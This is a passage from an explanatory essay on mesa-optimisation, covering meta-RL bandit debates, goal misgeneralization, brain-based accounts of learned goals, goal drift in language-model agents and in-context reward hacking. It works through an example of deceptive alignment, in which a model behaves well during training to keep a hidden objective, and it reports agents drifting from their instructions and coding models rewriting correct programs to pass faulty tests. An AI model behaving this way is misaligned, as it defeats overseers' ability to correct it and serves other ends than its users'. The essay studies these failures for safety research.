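Shah was willing to call such a policy a learning algorithm but thought it should not change readers' minds. He argued that any intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning will show mesa-optimisation if that means adapting without weight changes. If it means that the weights encode a search, the bandit results are almost no evidence for it, because a policy can behave this way without searching. Hubinger agreed that the result was not new and did not reveal the networks' internal structure.

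Nevan Wichers suggested that a simple policy might be enough: usually pick the image that has recently given the most reward, and occasionally pick at random. Gwern, another commenter, replied that meta-RL researchers claim their networks do more than this, because the networks' activity seems to track what an ideal Bayesian learner would need to know. This is a good reply to Wichers, but it gives Scholl's argument little support, because an ideal learner in the bandit example needs only the variable $b$, and updating $b$ involves no search.

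Scholl argued in a counter-reply that even if the simulated networks did not search, the theory would still be evidence about future AI systems for anyone who gives decent credence to the claims that the prefrontal cortex acquires its learning algorithm as the theory describes and that it performs search. The brain is the only highly competent general learner anyone has observed, so its features are a clue to what such learners tend to contain. Scholl also doubted that an agent like the one Duan and colleagues trained could find its way through mazes quickly without something that could reasonably be called search.

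Shah replied that if "search" is defined this broadly, a generally intelligent system trained by deep reinforcement learning would be a mesa-optimiser by definition, so no experiment could make this more likely. This objection defeats the broad version of Scholl's claim. It does not defeat the narrower version, about search in the prefrontal cortex, but that version is only as well supported as its two premises.

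### Search and control

Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the word "optimiser" covers two things. A selection process can try many options, get a score for each and output the best. A controller takes a single path through the world and can't go back to try another. A thermostat controls the temperature without comparing plans. A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside it, because it has to play one game well and does so by searching through possible moves.

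Demski treats the bandit as a control problem because the agent actually receives the outcome of every trial. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only systems that search. Demski questions this restriction because a controller without search could also push the world powerfully in a bad direction, though it would not explicitly plan to betray its designers.

A few days after Scholl's post, Demski applied the distinction to the meta-RL result. The inner learner might be more like a thermostat than a planner, but Demski considered a learned reinforcement learning algorithm more worrying than a thermostat because it can produce new behaviour in new situations.

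Demski also asked whether such networks learn new tasks or only recognise which familiar task they have been given. Suppose a network has learned that rain comes in streaks. It predicts more rain after each rainy day, which looks like learning from examples, but it is only applying a good model of the weather that it has already learned. If the patterns vary enough, the model starts to resemble a general learning algorithm, and Demski saw no sharp boundary between the two. The unit that tracks $b$ is clearly a case of recognition, since it only distinguishes between two familiar arrangements.

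Demski at first called Scholl's example significant evidence that mesa-optimisation is common. After the discussion, Demski considered it only a small amount of evidence, though thinking about the issues had still made inner alignment problems seem more likely to Demski.

Shah seems to have been right about the bandits, but Bush and colleagues have since provided much of the evidence that was missing in 2020. In their Sokoban experiments, they found plans inside a trained network and altered them. The claim that reward can train a network to plan therefore no longer depends on evidence from bandit tasks or brains. The experiments did not show that the network was planning for anything other than solving the puzzle.

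### The inference from brains to machines

Scholl's first premise is uncertain because no one seems to have tested it directly and the predictive account explains many of the same findings. The second is more plausible, since people clearly plan.

The argument also depends on the search arising from training within a lifetime. In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes doubted that a competitive optimiser would appear spontaneously, and noted that the Go program AlphaGo searches because its programmers built the search in. Evolution may likewise have built search into the cortex. If so, the brain would still be an example of mesa-optimisation, with evolution as the base optimiser, but it would be weak evidence about what a reward signal can produce in an ordinary recurrent network.

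Scholl found it notable that people do not regularly suffer catastrophic failures of inner alignment, and wondered whether the brain has some useful safeguard. Others objected that humanity as a whole is such a failure, since evolution selected for passing on genes and few people make that their aim. They also pointed out that a misaligned system need not look dysfunctional. But the meta-RL theory concerns mismatches between dopamine and prefrontal goals, not between evolution and human goals.

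*Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (Byrnes, 2020) gives a more relevant example, a person who refuses to try a drug for fear of addiction. The person's current goals prevent a reward signal from installing a new goal. This shows that human goals can oppose the reward system, but it is compatible with all three accounts of the prefrontal cortex.

### Adapting is different from having another objective

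The bandit task can distinguish fast adaptation from the pursuit of a different objective. Suppose that during training a green light comes on with every reward and at no other time. If one network updates $b$ from the rewards and another updates it from the light, the two behave identically in training.

Now suppose the light comes on only when there is no reward. After two rewarded choices of left, the first network gives left a 0.9 probability of being the better arm. The second gives it 0.1 and switches to the right. Both adapt within two trials, with fixed weights and the same arithmetic, so we can't tell from the speed of adaptation what a network is adapting towards. Neither network searches, so the second would not be a mesa-optimiser in the strict sense, even though it would behave badly.

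In the meta-RL experiments, Wang and Kurth-Nelson's networks and Fang and Rajan's transformers showed adaptation: they learned to get more of the reward they were trained on. The closest experiment to the light example is the simulation of dopamine stimulation, in which a network's choices followed a falsified prediction error. But that network had no other information about its rewards, so it could not have shown a preference for reward over the signal.

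Evidence of different objectives comes from other agents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies agents that keep their abilities in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that this can happen when training rarely distinguishes the intended goal from a substitute. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of 999 mazes out of 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner gets 99.9 percent of the available reward, so ordinary training, which maximises the average, barely penalises it. The paper proposes minimising the largest expected shortfall from the best policy instead, which makes the one unusual maze matter a lot. In experiments, this reduced the problem but did not always prevent it.

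The order of training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most agents learned to reach one object and then trained on a second goal for another 3 million steps. The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first.

The agents' preferences were surprisingly orderly, in that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. Features of the first goal stayed attractive after the second stage, even when they were not part of the second goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the new features of the second much less. The outer loop created the agents' goals by changing weights, so an agent can acquire an unintended goal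 without learning to learn.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that training will not change its objective. For example, a model's objective might be to reach corner B when training rewards corner A and only the first two of five episodes can change the model. If it goes to B immediately, it reaches B once before training corrects it, but if it goes to A in the first two episodes, it can go to B in the other three. This strategy requires an objective that extends beyond the current episode, an understanding of the training process and an expectation that training will end. The bandit networks show no sign of any of these. Their activity resets after every episode, and their training counts only the rewards within that episode.

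### Objectives that change in context

A language model agent usually receives its goal in its instructions, so what it pursues can change while its weights stay the same. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it tested drifted from their assigned goals under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each model ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages urged it to reduce emissions. The researchers measured drift by how much of the budget the model invested against its instructions.

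| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure | Only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, drifted noticeably |
| Taking over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted | Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift; only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal |
| Instructions changed from profit to emissions after 15 steps | Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old goal; GPT and Gemini models switched |

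These results show that earlier context can change which objective an agent's behaviour serves, but not that the agent contains a learner with its own objective. The model may just be continuing a pattern in its context. Menon and colleagues say the 2025 tests identified this as a major cause of drift. In a related test, some models invested new money correctly but failed to sell their old environmental stocks, which could be incompetence. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

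Researchers also disagree about whether language models pursue reward in context. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, showed models their previous answers with numerical rewards. The answers improved as this record grew, and the researchers concluded that the models were optimising the reward. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found that reversing, randomising or removing the rewards left the improvement almost unchanged across six models and four benchmarks.

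The earlier conclusion needed this control, which suggests that the models learned mostly from the examples and hardly needed the rewards, unlike Wang and colleagues' bandit networks. Improvement with frozen weights is therefore weak evidence of an inner reinforcement learner and even weaker evidence of a separate objective.

A third kind of failure comes from following feedback too closely. *COBALT* (2026) examines coding models that receive results from faulty tests and can change only their own programs. A model that rewrites a correct program to pass a faulty test has adapted to its feedback at the expense of what its user wanted. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. Because the error starts in the feedback, a model could fail this way without any hidden goal.

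### Where each account would place a learned goal

An artificial agent could develop an unintended goal in a different place depending on which of the three accounts its design followed. The table applies the green-light example to each account.

| Account | How the agent could come to follow the light |
|---|---|
| Striatal gating | The gates learn to store the light and ignore the reward |
| Meta-RL | The network's memory, inference and choices all come to depend on the light |
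| Predictive cortex | The cortex predicts both events, but the striatum attaches value to the light |

In a gating agent, the reward-trained part is a controller in Demski's sense, since it opens a gate without comparing plans. This part could still determine the goal of a system that does plan. In the 1-2-AX task, the stored digit determines which sequence counts as a target, so a wrongly opened gate would leave the agent competently looking for the wrong sequence. Researchers could check for this error by examining what opens the gates. In a meta-RL agent, the goal might be spread through the same connections as everything else, which would make it harder to find or correct.

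The predictive agent separates knowledge from values most clearly. Once the light no longer predicted the reward, the cortex could learn the new relationship from its prediction errors, and designers could retrain the values without rebuilding the agent's knowledge. But training a predictor without reward does not guarantee that it has no goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model may need to reproduce something like human planning to predict people.

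Byrnes's "steered optimiser" is close to this third account. Its designers write the inner learning algorithm, and reward signals steer it while it builds a model of the world. In mesa-optimisation, by contrast, training produces the inner algorithm. The designers of a steered optimiser would still not know the system's goals at a given moment, so an inner alignment problem would remain. Byrnes includes planning in the inner algorithm, whereas in Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' account, the cortex predicts and the basal ganglia choose.

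Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on Byrnes's later work, develops the comparison. In his theory, the cortex and striatum belong to a learning system, while the hypothalamus and brainstem form a mostly innate steering system that supplies the learning system's training signals. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, probably in an extended part of the striatum, learn to predict the steering system's responses, which connects learned concepts, such as a respected colleague, to innate reactions. There may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits, with different training signals.

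If that is right, the brain may partly solve the green-light problem by using more than one signal. For example, an innate response to the taste of juice would distinguish juice from a light that had always accompanied it. The essay cites fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron serving different compartments of a learning centre. This supports the idea of multiple teaching signals but does not test the Thought Assessors, and the essay says the theory's details are far from validated. It also says that Byrnes's model would be of little use to AI safety if large language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design.
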